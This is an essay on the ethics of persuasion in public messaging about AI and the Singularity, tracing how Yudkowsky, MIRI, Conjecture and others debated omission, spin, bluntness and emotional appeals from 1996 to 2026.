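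A publicist would find the argument about clever readers the easiest to accept, but it protects the fewest people, because it gives no reason to be careful with an audience that won't check. Sullivan himself summed it up as "Snappy memes for simple minds", with sophisticated ones for everybody else. His point about who acts on the message is more original. Philosophers of manipulation usually ask how a message affects the person who receives it, while Sullivan asked what that person would then do to everyone else. Watson similarly worried that violent people might hear only the catchphrase.

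Another member said that memetic engineering looked equivalent to "sales". Yudkowsky replied, "Almost, but not quite." Memetic engineers design the content as well as the presentation, and they want people to remember the idea and pass it on. This makes the practice sound more dangerous than selling, because a person who keeps adjusting an idea until it spreads may end up spreading something he never believed, while a salesman who exaggerates still has to deliver a particular car.

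The same member had suggested studying Hitler's ideas as an unusually virulent set. Yudkowsky answered that he knew how they worked, and that he would not put self-righteousness into the Singularity meme "even if it means the meme will not survive". But in his next sentence he said that if he decided the idea was going to become self-righteous anyway, he might add just enough self-righteousness to give it vitality, in a form that would keep out any other kind. This exception would rest on a guess about the future, made by the person who most wanted the idea to spread.

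### Advice he accepted

Some members did offer the practical help Yudkowsky had asked for. Chris Hind (1996) suggested tying the date to the year 2000, since many people already expected something world-changing to happen then. Damien Broderick (1996), who was halfway through writing a book on the Singularity called *The Spike*, proposed its title as a shorter word that non-mathematicians would find easier.

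The advice Yudkowsky liked best came from a correspondent who was probably Watson, since the objections continue hers. The correspondent told him that most people associate endings with grief, so he should promise "new beginnings" instead of the end of history. Yudkowsky agreed at once, delighted that somebody was thinking about psychology. The correspondent also warned him that people want to be in control, "not overrun by a juggernaut". He couldn't think of a way around that "without just plain lying", so he proposed to write that "WE will have powers beyond OUR imagination". Having refused to lie, he looked for a statement he believed that would give readers much the same impression as a lie.

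Yudkowsky planned something similar for uploading. He didn't think people would really have a choice, because by then they would be so intelligent that the correct decision would be obvious. The correspondent advised him to keep this to himself, and he decided to say that anyone who still wanted to stay in a physical body, once superintelligent, would undoubtedly be free to do so. A reader would take this as a promise that she could keep her body, while Yudkowsky expected she wouldn't want to. The answer closely resembles Mary's remark about her ex-boyfriend's illness. Yudkowsky believed it, but it would have reassured the reader by hiding what he thought would happen to her.

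His posts in the thread ended with a standing disclaimer: "Unless otherwise specified, I'm not telling you everything I know."

### Can an honest idea compete?

The phrase "memetic engineering" stayed in use on the list. In late December, Kathryn Aegis (1996) wrote that one form of it already had an informal name, "activism", and that a group of political organisers had eagerly adopted the vocabulary to explain what they did. James Rogers asked how narrowly one could target an idea, for instance at white women aged 34 to 37 in a single region, though he said he had no designs to control people. Eric Watt Forste (1996) doubted that anyone could target ideas so precisely, because minds and societies are too complex. Natasha Vita-More (1999) later defined a memetic engineer as someone who plans and manages ideas and "skillfully maneuvers" them in a chosen direction.

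In a January 1997 message that Yudkowsky (1997) quoted, Dan Fabulich asked how he could fight authoritarian ideas when his own could never become a dogma. Yudkowsky took him to mean that authoritarian ideas have a better chance of surviving because Extropianism deliberately rejects many of the methods that help ideas survive. If that is right, honest movements tend to lose, and anyone who thinks the outcome matters enormously has a reason to be less honest.

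Nobody in these exchanges produced evidence that it is right. Sullivan's argument about clever readers is a partial answer, since a movement that needs only a few thoughtful people can be much more careful than one that needs a majority of humanity. Three years later, Yudkowsky had moved to roughly this position.

### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity*, written in 1999 and 2000, set out how to build a self-improving AI, preferably by 2005 and at the latest by 2010. He feared that nanotechnological weapons would otherwise arrive first and kill most or all of humanity. The immediate purpose of publicity was to find founders, funders, writers and brilliant programmers. He estimated that producing one helpful Singularitarian took at least a thousand readers, or about a tenth as many if the audience was already comfortable with futuristic technology. He therefore wanted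 to start with the technology site Slashdot, the magazine *Mondo 2000* and science-fiction magazines, and try to convert Silicon Valley later.

Yudkowsky used his scale of "shock levels", which runs from 0 to 4, to decide how much to tell each audience. In October 2000 he explained that the scale measures what people can accept calmly rather than what they have heard about. Someone at level 2 should be able to think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". He put New Age believers at about minus 3 because pyramids still impressed them. Nanotechnology and AI belong around level 3, and level 4 includes the Singularity and the godlike minds he called Powers.

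The Plan's general rule was to minimise jumps of more than two levels, so detailed pictures of level 4 were only for audiences at level 2 or above. Since a writer can't say much about the Singularity without reaching level 3, Yudkowsky conceded that the general public might eventually have to jump three levels. Too little shock would bore people, and shock strengthened any reaction, good or bad. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, called such a scale "a key tool of memetic engineering" in *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, and noted that careful wording could move people up it.

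Yudkowsky used the scale to avoid opposition as well as confusion, and this considerably affected what an article could say. An introductory article for readers at levels 1 and 2 could mention nanotechnology and AI, and could say that nobody can predict what a more intelligent mind would do. Under his approach, it should leave out the feedback effect, in which each improved mind designs a better one. In 1996 he had thought this was the part other people failed to grasp, and it is the main reason for expecting a Singularity rather than a series of impressive inventions. Readers would have missed both the argument that convinced the believers and the best reason for alarm. He did offer one sentence for writers who needed to shock readers quickly, a question about "what happens when computer-based AIs are doing the research".

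### Keeping it out of politics

Yudkowsky listed others whose reactions the movement would have to worry about, including politicians, televangelists, Greenpeace, teenagers and "truck drivers who've lost their jobs". He wrote in the Plan that the safest path would need sympathetic programmers, rich supporters, no interference from politicians, no television fad, and the "citadels of technophobia worrying about something else". He thought any campaign to prepare the general public should wait until it was necessary or the movement could withstand a public fight. If Singularitarians could reach the Singularity without its ever becoming a question of public policy, he thought "maybe" they should.

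He doubted they could. He thought the Singularity was such a powerful idea that somebody would spread it even if he didn't, and that hostile versions were bound to appear. Supporters could try to arrive first with favourable ideas, prepare replies, spread their own ideas faster, or "corrupt the negative memes" so that these no longer led to active opposition. He concluded that the ethical question of leaving "the average guy" out of humanity's victory was "somewhat moot", because everybody would hear about the Singularity sooner or later.

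That conclusion doesn't follow. The average guy might eventually hear about the Singularity, but too late to object, and much of the strategy depended on his not objecting. The argument also has the same form as the 1996 exception for self-righteousness: something undesirable will happen anyway, so we may as well do it first and do it better. This can be a good reason to speak early, but it is very little help in deciding which methods are acceptable.

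Yudkowsky's deeper reason for avoiding politics was his belief that the hardest decisions about a superintelligent AI were engineering questions, and that whoever understood the system best should make them. He thought even a vote of the entire planet probably wouldn't help. He expected that once people saw the matter as political, every television commentator would second-guess the engineers, and someone would ask, "Who gave us the power to decide the fate of humanity?" Most outsiders would think this an excellent question, but he offered it as a reason to keep the subject out of politics.

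He was open about all of this, though. His plan for avoiding public attention was on the web for anyone to read, and he argued that toning down the advanced sites was pointless because opponents would accuse the movement of plotting to end humanity "regardless of whether or not we admit to it". He also wanted the future Singularity Institute to publish its accounts and everyone's salary.

In the companion *Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky applied some of the same caution to the movement's own members. He wrote that anyone with a mystical or religious reason for supporting the Singularity should ideally mention it "at most once" and then keep quiet, partly because going public would attract "a lot of loonies". He admitted that "gag order" might be too strong. He had earlier told writers in the form-letter thread not to mention the word "Extropian" unless they had to, because they were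 promoting an idea and not a "cult phenomenon". Sullivan replied that some members found the strong version of the Singularity more cultish than Extropianism.

The Principles also contain something close to a reply to Sullivan's fear of Nazi scientists. Under their definition, a person who wants a private Singularity that leaves everybody else behind is not a Singularitarian. Yudkowsky included this condition because he feared that such people would hijack the idea, though it is doubtful that a definition could do much to stop them.

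### The Ten Suggestions

On 2 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000), in *Memetics*, condensed the strategy into ten commandments in mock-biblical English. In plain language they are:

1. Ask the audience to take the subject seriously, and don't put on a show of disbelief.
2. Keep your sense of humour.
3. Give people enough future shock to feel it, but not enough to send them "screaming into the night".
4. Don't fight on your opponent's ground or follow the script that a technophobe expects. Use future shock to break the pattern.
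5. If you feel strongly about something, make the audience feel it too.
6. Avoid arguments that people have learned to find unacceptable in themselves. Offer knowledge and relief for the suffering poor before immortality and wealth.
7. Meet quasi-religious objections with higher emotions, such as courage and the wish to heal the world, and don't rail against superstition.
8. Include web references, because 2,500 words can't cover the subject.
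9. Leave endless caveats out of the article and put them on those web pages.
10. Say only what is true, and build only emotions and ideas that will survive the whole story.

The tenth suggestion is the largest change since 1996, when the sole goal was to spread the idea. Yudkowsky's planned sentence about keeping one's body would fail it, because a reader's relief wouldn't last once she learned what he expected her to choose. The eighth and ninth suggestions also gave caveats a proper place by making it part of the writer's job to give every reader the link. Yudkowsky had sent Finney to his web page in 1996, but as a way of ending a discussion. The suggestions also dropped the end of history and any hurry to reach a majority of the human race.

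The author still decided how much each audience could stand and arranged the material by its likely effect. Under the sixth suggestion, for example, a supporter who mainly wants to live for ever should talk first about the poor, because the audience disapproves of wanting to live for ever. This only changes the order if he cares about both, but if he hardly thinks about the poor, he is hiding his motives. The tenth suggestion forbids hiding them only if readers would lose their sympathy once they knew. None of the ten suggestions is to say how likely these outcomes are.

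### Publicity arrives

Yudkowsky and his backers founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Many of its supporters talked on SL4, a mailing list named after the highest shock level.

Journalists noticed the Institute the following spring, when it released guidelines for "Friendly AI", or AI that would be benevolent towards people. On 19 April, Arctic Fox (2001) pointed readers to recent SL4 discussions about the public reaction to the Singularity and how the Institute should handle the media. The same post quotes Adrian Tymes, who urged Yudkowsky to publish all his design notes while people were paying attention. Tymes thought that how this sudden interest was handled could determine whether the Singularity came with Friendly AI in 2005–2010 or with unfriendly AI in 2030 or later, although he put the chance of that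 in single digits at best. He wanted the publicity to attract engineers, and did not discuss whether the public should have a say.

Yudkowsky seems to have been fairly candid with reporters. He told the journalist Declan McCullagh that he was acting because his actions gave "the greatest available probability of success", not necessarily because he expected to succeed. Someone following only the advice to inspire people and leave out the caveats might have omitted that qualification.

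That August, the Extropians discussed how scientists were losing the public debate over cloning. One member advised others to "be/sound *very* reasonable", since some arguments against technology would make sense and deserved patience. Much of the ethics of spin concerns the difference between being reasonable and sounding reasonable. Someone replied in agreement and warned that transhumanists who didn't understand the media, or who had bad arguments, could ruin everyone else's efforts.

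Some SL4 members had little hope for public debate, however well conducted. In May 2003, a member called Samantha (2003) argued against leaving authority over AI with the public, most of whom, she said, believed in demons, couldn't find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. "Your faith in them is touching," she told her opponent. Even if her description was accurate, voters who can't do algebra still have an interest in whether a machine replaces them, and their ignorance is also a reason to explain things to them.

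The Institute's own public language had become milder by then. Emerson (2004) introduced it in its bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, as "a nonprofit and community for humane AI research". The Institute later ran Singularity Summits, and Hanson complained in *Singularity PR Dupes?* that most of the distinguished speakers there would not address the controversial claims.

### A political movement or an advertising campaign

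Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted the public debate that Yudkowsky had hoped to avoid. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he argued that people use whatever power they have when the stakes are high, so a political process has to settle the matter. He held that democracies handle war, famine and disease better than authoritarian governments do, but that lobbyists usually decide issues that don't interest the public. He therefore called for public education and a broad movement to regulate the design of intelligent machines, like those for consumer safety and arms control.

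Hibbard's disagreement with the Plan was partly about facts. Yudkowsky expected public involvement to bring delay and meddling that might let a worse technology win. Hibbard thought machines far more intelligent than people would give enormous power to whoever set their goals, most likely a human elite. If he was right, leaving the decision to the engineers was itself a political choice that the people it affected had not made.

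He listed nine matters that would compete for public attention, including both opportunities and threats. Machines might do every job and produce wealth for everyone, or leave an idle population dependent on them. Governments might start more wars if they could fight without risking their own citizens. People who made friends with conscious machines might stop believing that the human soul is unique. He also told readers to be sceptical of any discussion of life after the Singularity, including his own. But he was not a neutral educator, because he had already chosen regulation as a middle way between a ban and no rules at all, and wanted the public to reach the same conclusion.

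Two years later, Jack Harney (2007) made a very different proposal in the journal of Terasem, a transhumanist movement associated with the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt. He feared that religious and political institutions would outlaw the new technologies and delay the Singularity for generations. Instead of letting the press "control the spin", he wanted a committee to plan every step of the public introduction. Its members would include scientists, marketers and leaders such as Rothblatt, Minsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Harney also suggested Hollywood producers, special-effects experts and the people behind Budweiser's television commercials. The committee would divide the public into groups, prepare lessons for each and sell every advance as a welcome improvement, so that nobody would see a threat and put up barriers.

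"This may sound like manipulation, but it is not that," Harney wrote. He called it teaching, because good teachers find out what their students know and take care not to overload them. The comparison holds for the pace of the lessons but not for their purpose. A teacher simplifies so that students can eventually understand the subject well enough to argue with her, but Harney's committee would simplify so that people didn't object before the technology arrived. He also made the duty to persuade depend on the Singularity being good for everyone, which objectors would dispute, and his plan gave them no chance to do so.

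Hibbard and Harney were both concerned about the people with the least. Hibbard wanted machines to serve the unhappiest people first, and Harney, following a rule of Rothblatt's, thought the least educated religious believers had the most to gain. Hibbard listed the threat to their beliefs among the things the public should argue about, and accepted that the argument would be "complex and chaotic". Harney saw the same beliefs as a barrier to reaching these people, and thought advertisers might help him get past it. He was willing to let people in the future choose their own moral code, but only after his committee had planned every step toward that future.

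## Leaving things out

Harney's committee could have stopped people from seeing a threat while teaching only true lessons, by leaving the threats out.

An omission can mislead because of what listeners infer from it. They usually assume that a speaker who knew something more important would have mentioned it, so they take the worst danger they hear about to be the worst one the speaker has in mind. To judge whether an omission is misleading, one therefore has to know what the speaker believes and what listeners will assume in place of the missing part, as well as what the text says.

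In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025), the president of MIRI, gives the example of a dinner with an elected official, where he encouraged the other guests to say what really worried them about AI. The boldest remark was that future systems might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe humanity out, and that this could start in as little as three years. An official who had never heard of this risk might have concluded that the experts were mainly worried about Iran.

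### Whether any message is neutral

Speakers accused of leaving something out often reply that no message is neutral, because every message selects and every selection favours somebody. This is true, as Kahneman and Tversky's disease experiment illustrates. It also means that pointing out an omission is never a sufficient objection. Someone who warns about AI doesn't have to mention its benefits in every sentence, and someone who sells it doesn't have to recite the risks.

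Every presentation leaves things out, but some selections are worse than others. An advertisement for a flat can't describe everything, yet a tenant who finds that the bedroom floods every spring has a fair complaint if the landlord knew and didn't mention it. She doesn't need to say what a perfectly neutral advertisement would look like to make that complaint.

Gabriel Alfour, an AI safety campaigner and a co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, has a definition that fits her complaint. In *On lies and liars*, he uses "anti-information" for anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. This test compares how wrong the audience is before and after the message, so nobody has to find a neutral version of the message. Alfour admits he simplifies a great deal himself, since one post can't cover everything.

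Alfour's definition is harder to apply when a message both informs and misleads. Someone who hears the invented warning about AI may learn, correctly, that some leading researchers fear extinction, and conclude, wrongly, that most of them expect it. He doesn't explain how to weigh the gain against the loss. It is easier for a speaker to ask himself whether he would have included the missing fact if it had helped his side.

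### Invariance under the whole story

Yudkowsky's tenth suggestion of 2000, to build only emotions and ideas that will survive the whole story, summarizes a rule he explained in *The Plan to Singularity*. He contrasted this rule with two stricter standards. In his account, scientists must mention every possible objection to a theory, including objections that rest on the reader's assumptions and not the author's. Serious journalists must present an idea whole and let the public decide, and they regard a partial version meant to make a better impression as a form of lying.

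He thought magazine articles couldn't meet the scientific standard, partly for lack of room and partly because some publishers want to give readers only "the illusion of understanding" and object to hints that there is more to the matter. He also thought readers knew that a flat statement might be just the author's opinion, though he conceded this was less true of factual claims than of moral and political ones. The journalists' standard troubled him more, and he wrote that it would have been hard to argue with in 1990.

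The web had changed his mind. Once an article could carry a link, Yudkowsky stopped treating it as the whole message and thought instead about all the pages a reader might go on to. He sorted these into three tiers:

- **First-step documents** are articles, television interviews and any web pages that outsiders link to. Most of their audience has never heard of the Singularity.
- **Second-step documents** are the websites that the first-step documents mention. Their readers care enough, or are horrified enough, or are having enough fun, to look them up.
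- **Third-step documents** are all the other websites on the subject, including the Plan itself. Long-time supporters read them, as do newcomers who keep following links.

The main rule for the first tier is that a writer may leave things out to save space or to avoid frightening readers away, but only if readers could keep the remaining reasoning and emotions after learning the whole story. The full story may differ in scale and concrete detail. Yudkowsky compared a group of benevolent, roughly human-sized beings working for the common good with AI-born minds rewriting the Solar System molecule by molecule. He held that both pictures involve the same benefits, risks, hopes and fears, and differ only in how much future shock they cause.

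The rule has two parts. First, someone who goes on to read everything shouldn't feel that the first article was a lie. Second, the writer mustn't say anything she doesn't believe, or appeal to any emotion she wouldn't think it right to rely on herself. The second part is necessary because a liar could satisfy the first by keeping everything she wrote consistent.

Yudkowsky gave an example that fails both. Suppose he described a Singularity in which humans with enhanced intelligence remain mortal and help by making scientific advances. He didn't believe in that Singularity, and a reader who later learned that he planned to "take apart the world on the molecular level" would realise this. His solution was to stay vague about what form the help would take. Each reader would then imagine as much as she could, and on reaching the second tier she would decide that she had pictured it badly, not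 that he had deceived her.

### The readers who stop

This solution is the weakest part of the rule. The writer thinks a reader will imagine something milder than he himself expects, and he keeps his words vague so that she can. Her mistake keeps her calm, so it is hard to see how he can aim to avoid panic without also aiming at the mistake, though he might say he merely foresees it. If he aims at both, he is deceiving her, even if she later blames her own imagination.

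The two pictures probably also differ in more than scale. Someone might welcome a few brilliant new scientists and still object to anybody dismantling the planet, even with good intentions. She would want to know who had agreed to the plan and whether anyone could undo a mistake. For her, the scale is a reason to object, and a vague article conceals it. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the author decides what counts as mere detail and is unlikely to notice objections he doesn't share.

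The rule also fully protects only people who read on. Suppose that 100,000 people read an article and 5% of them follow the link. Then 5,000 people learn what the writer really expects, and the other 95,000 keep whatever impression the article gave them. Even if 20% followed the link, 80,000 people would still be left with that impression.

Yudkowsky estimated that finding one helpful recruit takes at least a thousand readers, so this article would find him at most about 100. That is a good result for someone who needs recruits, and the recruits are the people most likely to read everything. But for each recruit, 950 other readers never get past the article. Those readers vote, and they talk to friends who haven't seen the link. Yudkowsky considered the friends and concluded that a first-step document should be innocuous enough not to cause panic and opposition when somebody repeated only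 the highlights, which protects the movement more than it protects the friends.

The 95,000 get some benefit from the rule, because they read the same words as everyone else and so benefit when the writer avoids falsehoods that a better-informed reader would catch. But the rule doesn't correct the impressions they formed by filling in the gaps themselves. A stricter rule would protect them too. It would have writers assume that nobody will follow the link, and leave out only what wouldn't change most readers' judgement.

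### The rule applied to the two messages

If the campaigner and the executive each put a link to a full account under their sentence, a reader of the warning would find the odds there and an explanation of what "cannot control" means. She would still have her main reason for concern, because leading experts do say that AI could kill everyone, and she would probably still feel some alarm. But if she had thought the companies had already lost control of their systems, and learned from the full account that the danger lies in later ones, she would feel tricked. The campaigner could prevent this by writing "systems they may not be able to control".

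The reader may also discover that the campaigner wants somebody to build superintelligence eventually. MIRI (2024), which campaigns for a worldwide halt, says in a footnote to its communications strategy that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic. This is consistent with the warning, but a supporter who dislikes the technology might feel used.

The promise depends more on what the full account contains. Suppose it shows that most of the delay comes from finding out whether new drugs work in patients. The reader can still hope for cures, though perhaps not within a decade. But she will lose her impatience with regulators, which depended on the idea that they were the main obstacle, and that impatience is what the executive wanted her to act on. If the account instead gave good evidence that unnecessary rules cause most of the delay, this part of the promise would pass,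 though the executive would also have to believe that what he promised will happen.

### Toning beliefs down

Speakers also leave out their boldest beliefs to avoid sounding like cranks. This omission can be mistaken for modesty, which makes it easy to excuse.

Users of LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, argued about the practice in 2010 after a graduate student in mathematics posted *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), which argued that speakers with low credibility make audiences less willing to think about existential risk, "whether or not the speakers' claims are valid". The student thought that each claim listeners find absurd also lowers their opinion of the cause the speaker supports.

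The student's main example was Yudkowsky's remark that if a meteorite hit him, a colleague would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". Most of the smart people the student met in graduate school who had heard of Yudkowsky didn't find his claims credible. The student believed that hearing of him had made them less interested in existential risk, and advised donors to withhold money from the Singularity Institute until its staff became more careful.

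Others disagreed about how serious the problem was. According to the post, Carl Shulman thought the institute had done the cause some harm but more good. Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, apparently thought that people who were put off so easily were too irrational to be worth reaching, though the student acknowledged that this might be a misunderstanding. One commenter wanted even true statements to be worded more diplomatically when anyone could read them. In 2014 the student added a note saying that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute, and that the concerns it raised were legitimate but less important than they had seemed.

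The student's evidence was an impression of some acquaintances, but the effect is plausible. Whether it justifies leaving something out depends on what that is. The public loses nothing if Yudkowsky doesn't say who would replace him. But the argument applies to any claim that an audience finds incredible, and in 2010 many people would have found it especially incredible that AI might exterminate humanity. A movement that followed the advice consistently would have stopped mentioning the risk of extinction, even though it wanted to prevent it.

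### Whether hiding a belief is lying

In 2023, Connor Leahy, then Conjecture's chief executive, and Gabe Alfour published "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy". The essay describes a line of reasoning that they said they had heard from too many people worried about AI. These people thought it would be best to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence, but that this wasn't feasible. They would therefore support something feasible and keep their more extreme views quiet so that others took them seriously, without telling any outright lies. Leahy and Alfour answered that people who hide their beliefs in ways that predictably mislead others are lying, whatever their intentions.

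Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises not to go beyond certain levels of capability without matching safeguards. They said that many safety researchers praised these policies loudly while privately thinking that a saner world would stop all such development. When Leahy and Gabe called for a stop, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. Outsiders took researchers' silence as disagreement with a stop, and everyone who kept quiet made it harder for the next person to speak. Researchers who felt confined by the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people treat as respectable, were helping to keep it narrow.

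That is the best argument in the essay, and it doesn't depend on calling silence a lie. Many readers objected to the word "lie". One replied that "mislead" would have been more accurate, and that supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance, as long as she doesn't hide her preference elsewhere. Another, commenting on *Lying is cowardice not strategy* at LessWrong, said the essay's phrase "lying for personal gain" failed its own standard, because readers would take it to mean selfishness when many of the people it described wanted influence to do good.

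Researchers sometimes define *dishonesty* as broadly as Leahy and Alfour define lying. Chicago Booth reports that Huppert and Levine use it for communication that "fosters false beliefs in others", which can include dodging questions. Alfour used the stronger word, "lie", in *On lies and liars*, though he accepted some lies, such as those that protect a famous person's privacy or save a friend from a murderer. He also counted a colleague's fifth over-optimistic deadline as a lie, and said that honest people can lie by repeating their group's bad arguments. If "lie" covers all of this, people can no longer tell from the word whether a speaker meant to mislead.

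The essay said the "loudest silence" came from Paul Christiano, whose work had helped shape responsible scaling policies. He replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He often said the risk would be lower if developers could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. Meanwhile, a campaign directed by a Conjecture employee had sent a truck around London's Parliament Square playing a video in which Christiano put the overall chance of doom at 50%. Leahy and Gabe could say they were complaining about his silence on stopping, not on the danger. But Christiano may sincerely have doubted that a stop was practical. If so, his caveat was part of his view rather than a way of hiding it.

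Outsiders often can't tell whether a speaker has left something out. The LessWrong commenters also discussed a Senate hearing at which Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, answered a question about apocalyptic risks from AI by saying, in effect, that he didn't know. One commenter suspected from his career that he had more definite views. Another pointed out that the senator had finished by asking how fast the technology was moving, so Matheny may have been unsure only about that. Nobody in the exchange knew what he believed, so they couldn't say what, if anything, he had left out. One of them suggested that a better answer would have been to admit that forecasting is very difficult and then say that the catastrophic concerns seem credible.

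In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a former Conjecture employee who posts as OliviaJ agreed that concealment makes honesty harder for everyone else, but thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words. OliviaJ had once made a very similar complaint, but became more sympathetic to people who work with government after moving to Washington.

Employees of AI companies can mislead people by staying silent, too. *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, by Buteau and Bagiński, addresses researchers who joined these companies to make AI safer but would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence. When a worried expert takes such a job and says nothing, outsiders will probably assume that she accepts the company's plan, and the company benefits without saying anything false.

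### Speaking bluntly

MIRI, the successor to the institute that the mathematics student had criticised, chose to be blunt, although several people had told its communications manager to be more diplomatic. It thought that other organisations were already offering a watered-down message, even though many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private, and that audiences know when someone is manipulating them. Most importantly, it thought that only the "full unvarnished message" would persuade governments to do something as drastic as shutting down frontier AI development.

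These reasons are largely about what works, and MIRI says it chose its style because it had "the best chance of real success". Klenk might compare MIRI to the politician who uses rational arguments only because they win votes. However, MIRI also says it wants to keep talking to technical experts because they can hold it to a high standard, which a purely tactical organisation would be unlikely to want.

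A blunt message can still leave out a great deal. MIRI planned a short book for the general public and a detailed online reference for the nuance the book would have to omit. Yudkowsky's tiers of 2000 were similar, but the mild article came first and the shocking websites came later, so people who stopped early would underestimate what he had in mind. People who read only MIRI's book get the shock but miss some of the complications, so they may think the case is more settled than it is. That is still a mistake, but they at least know what MIRI wants and can oppose it.

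Before Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, Soares argued that its endorsements showed people were ready for plain speech. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He also disclosed that few of the celebrities they emailed had replied, and that most elected officials and people working in AI had declined to comment. This is a good way to present a favourable selection, because readers can see how much to discount it.

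Soares also proposed testing for omissions by asking whether the speaker has communicated the core of the situation, and how dire it is, as the speaker sees it. He added that this doesn't mean causing as much concern as possible. His test improves on Yudkowsky's rule because it applies to the first thing an audience hears and protects people who never follow a link. It would also apply to optimists. An executive who thinks AI will probably cure diseases but might end civilisation would fail if he mentioned only the cures.

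It is less clear that blunt messages work better. Soares had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, to be much more explicit about extinction. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. One of its drafters thought a slightly weaker version might have become law, while Soares thought politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary regulation of a promising industry because it didn't mention the real danger. He admitted that the veto fitted both explanations. A commenter thought opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable, which would have helped blunt and cautious speakers alike.

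Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, offers more evidence in favour of bluntness. He argues that most politicians have never heard of the extinction risk, so the main task is to inform them, and that policy organisations worry too much about respectability. His group, ControlAI, briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers and gained 112 supporters, despite advice to stick to current issues. This shows that plain talk of extinction doesn't drive all politicians away, but ControlAI had no comparison group that heard a milder message.

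Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* is more concerned with who else hears the warnings. After an attack that some opponents of AI celebrated and AI safety insiders condemned, it suggested that the violence may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political action. Watson and Sullivan had similar fears in 1996. If the article is right, being honest about the danger wasn't enough, because frightened people also needed something peaceful to do.

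Some defenders of discretion think blunt speakers also leave out too much. One commenter, replying to Soares from the perspective of someone who puts the risk near 25%, said he couldn't honestly tell people the race "should stop" without saying how, because some ways of stopping it would make things much worse. He compared doing so to the Iranian leftists who campaigned against the Shah without knowing what would replace him. Another commenter replied that people with such views often tell outsiders only that a stop is naive, and never mention that they would stop AI if they could. The first admitted he had sometimes done this and said he was trying to mention that wish too. A speaker can say both things in one sentence: "I wish they would all stop, but I don't know a safe way to make them." That is short enough even for public speakers, who, as a commenter on the Conjecture essay had warned,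 don't get many words.

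## Appealing to fear and hope

A speaker can include every important fact and still mislead people about how much those facts matter, by making them more frightened or hopeful than the facts warrant. An emotion is fitting when its object has the features that the emotion responds to. Fear responds to danger, so it is fitting if the danger is real, and proportionate if it matches the size and likelihood of the harm. Likewise, hope is fitting if the prospect of benefit is real, and proportionate if it matches the size and likelihood of the benefit.

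Whether a danger counts as "real" has to depend on the evidence available at the time. Someone who leaves a building when the smoke alarm sounds has responded well even if there turns out to be no fire. Likewise, a 5% chance of human extinction is a real danger even if extinction never happens. Proportion is harder to judge, because nobody can feel eight billion times as frightened for humanity as for one person, and people differ in how much risk they will accept. The standard can still rule out gross mismatches, such as panic over a one-in-a-million accident or indifference to a 5% chance of extinction.

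A fear can also be useful without being fitting. A father who wants to keep his children away from a pond could tell them that a monster lives in it. The story might save their lives, but they would learn nothing from it about deep water, and it would protect them only until they stopped believing in monsters.

### When a feeling gives a reason

An emotional appeal gives the audience a reason when it makes them take seriously a fact that supports the conclusion. Suppose a campaigner wants hospitals to test AI systems before using them. She describes a patient who died after a system recommended ten times the right dose, and explains that a simple test would have caught the fault. The death that horrifies her listeners is also a reason to test. If she instead showed photographs of dying children without saying what AI had to do with their deaths, she might collect more signatures, but she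 would have given no reason for testing. Her listeners could say little more about why they signed than that the photographs upset them.

Even a fitting fear supports less than speakers often want it to. Fear of losing control of AI is a reason to want somebody to act, but it doesn't settle what they should do. Some people who share the fear want to halt development, while others want the most careful developers to build transformative AI first. A speaker who goes straight from the danger to his own bill has left out the argument that the bill is the right response.

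### The Plan's rules on emotion

The Ten Suggestions told Singularity advocates to make audiences feel what the advocates felt. Defending this advice in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky granted that technology enthusiasts had good reason to distrust emotional arguments, which are easy to abuse, but he told anyone who was afraid to be emotional to "get over it". He thought enthusiasm about saving the world was rational and that the gut responses it produces could lead to intelligent choices. He also thought decades of television had taught people to see unnatural things, including eternal life and infinite wealth, as immoral, so the Suggestions put nobler appeals first.

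His basic rule was to appeal only to emotions that the writer personally uses. This requires more than sincerity, because a person can feel an emotion without using it. A campaigner who feels dread at night but sensibly ignores it when she plans her life shouldn't ask an audience to base decisions on it. The rule also stops a cynic from spreading a fear he finds silly. But it still allows appeals to fear by a speaker who has panicked and bases his own decisions on that panic. Noggle's theory leaves the same gap for the sincere racist.

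Yudkowsky also allowed writers to put hope before risk. He expected better reactions if readers could respond to the exciting parts of the Singularity before reaching a long discussion of why most of its apparent drawbacks didn't matter. Someone already attached to "Apotheosis", his word for the godlike future he hoped for, might find it easier to accept the risks of getting there. He admitted that one could call this leading someone "down the garden path", but said one could also call it people's built-in sense of costs and benefits working correctly, "depending on what you think is the actual correct answer".

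He ruled out using a reader's attachment to persuade her that there were no risks, which would exploit what she wanted to believe.

The admission about the garden path concedes a great deal, because the reader is trying to find out whether the risks are worth taking, and a method that is honest only if they are gives her no protection if they aren't. Yudkowsky's safeguard was that she could second-guess the author in later documents, but she would have to read them, and by then she would already be attached to the idea. He also prohibited writers from using hope to argue that the risks don't exist, but allowed them to use it to prepare readers for an argument that most of the risks are moot. These uses are similar, and a reader who has fallen in love with an idea will struggle to tell them apart.

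### Whether the order matters

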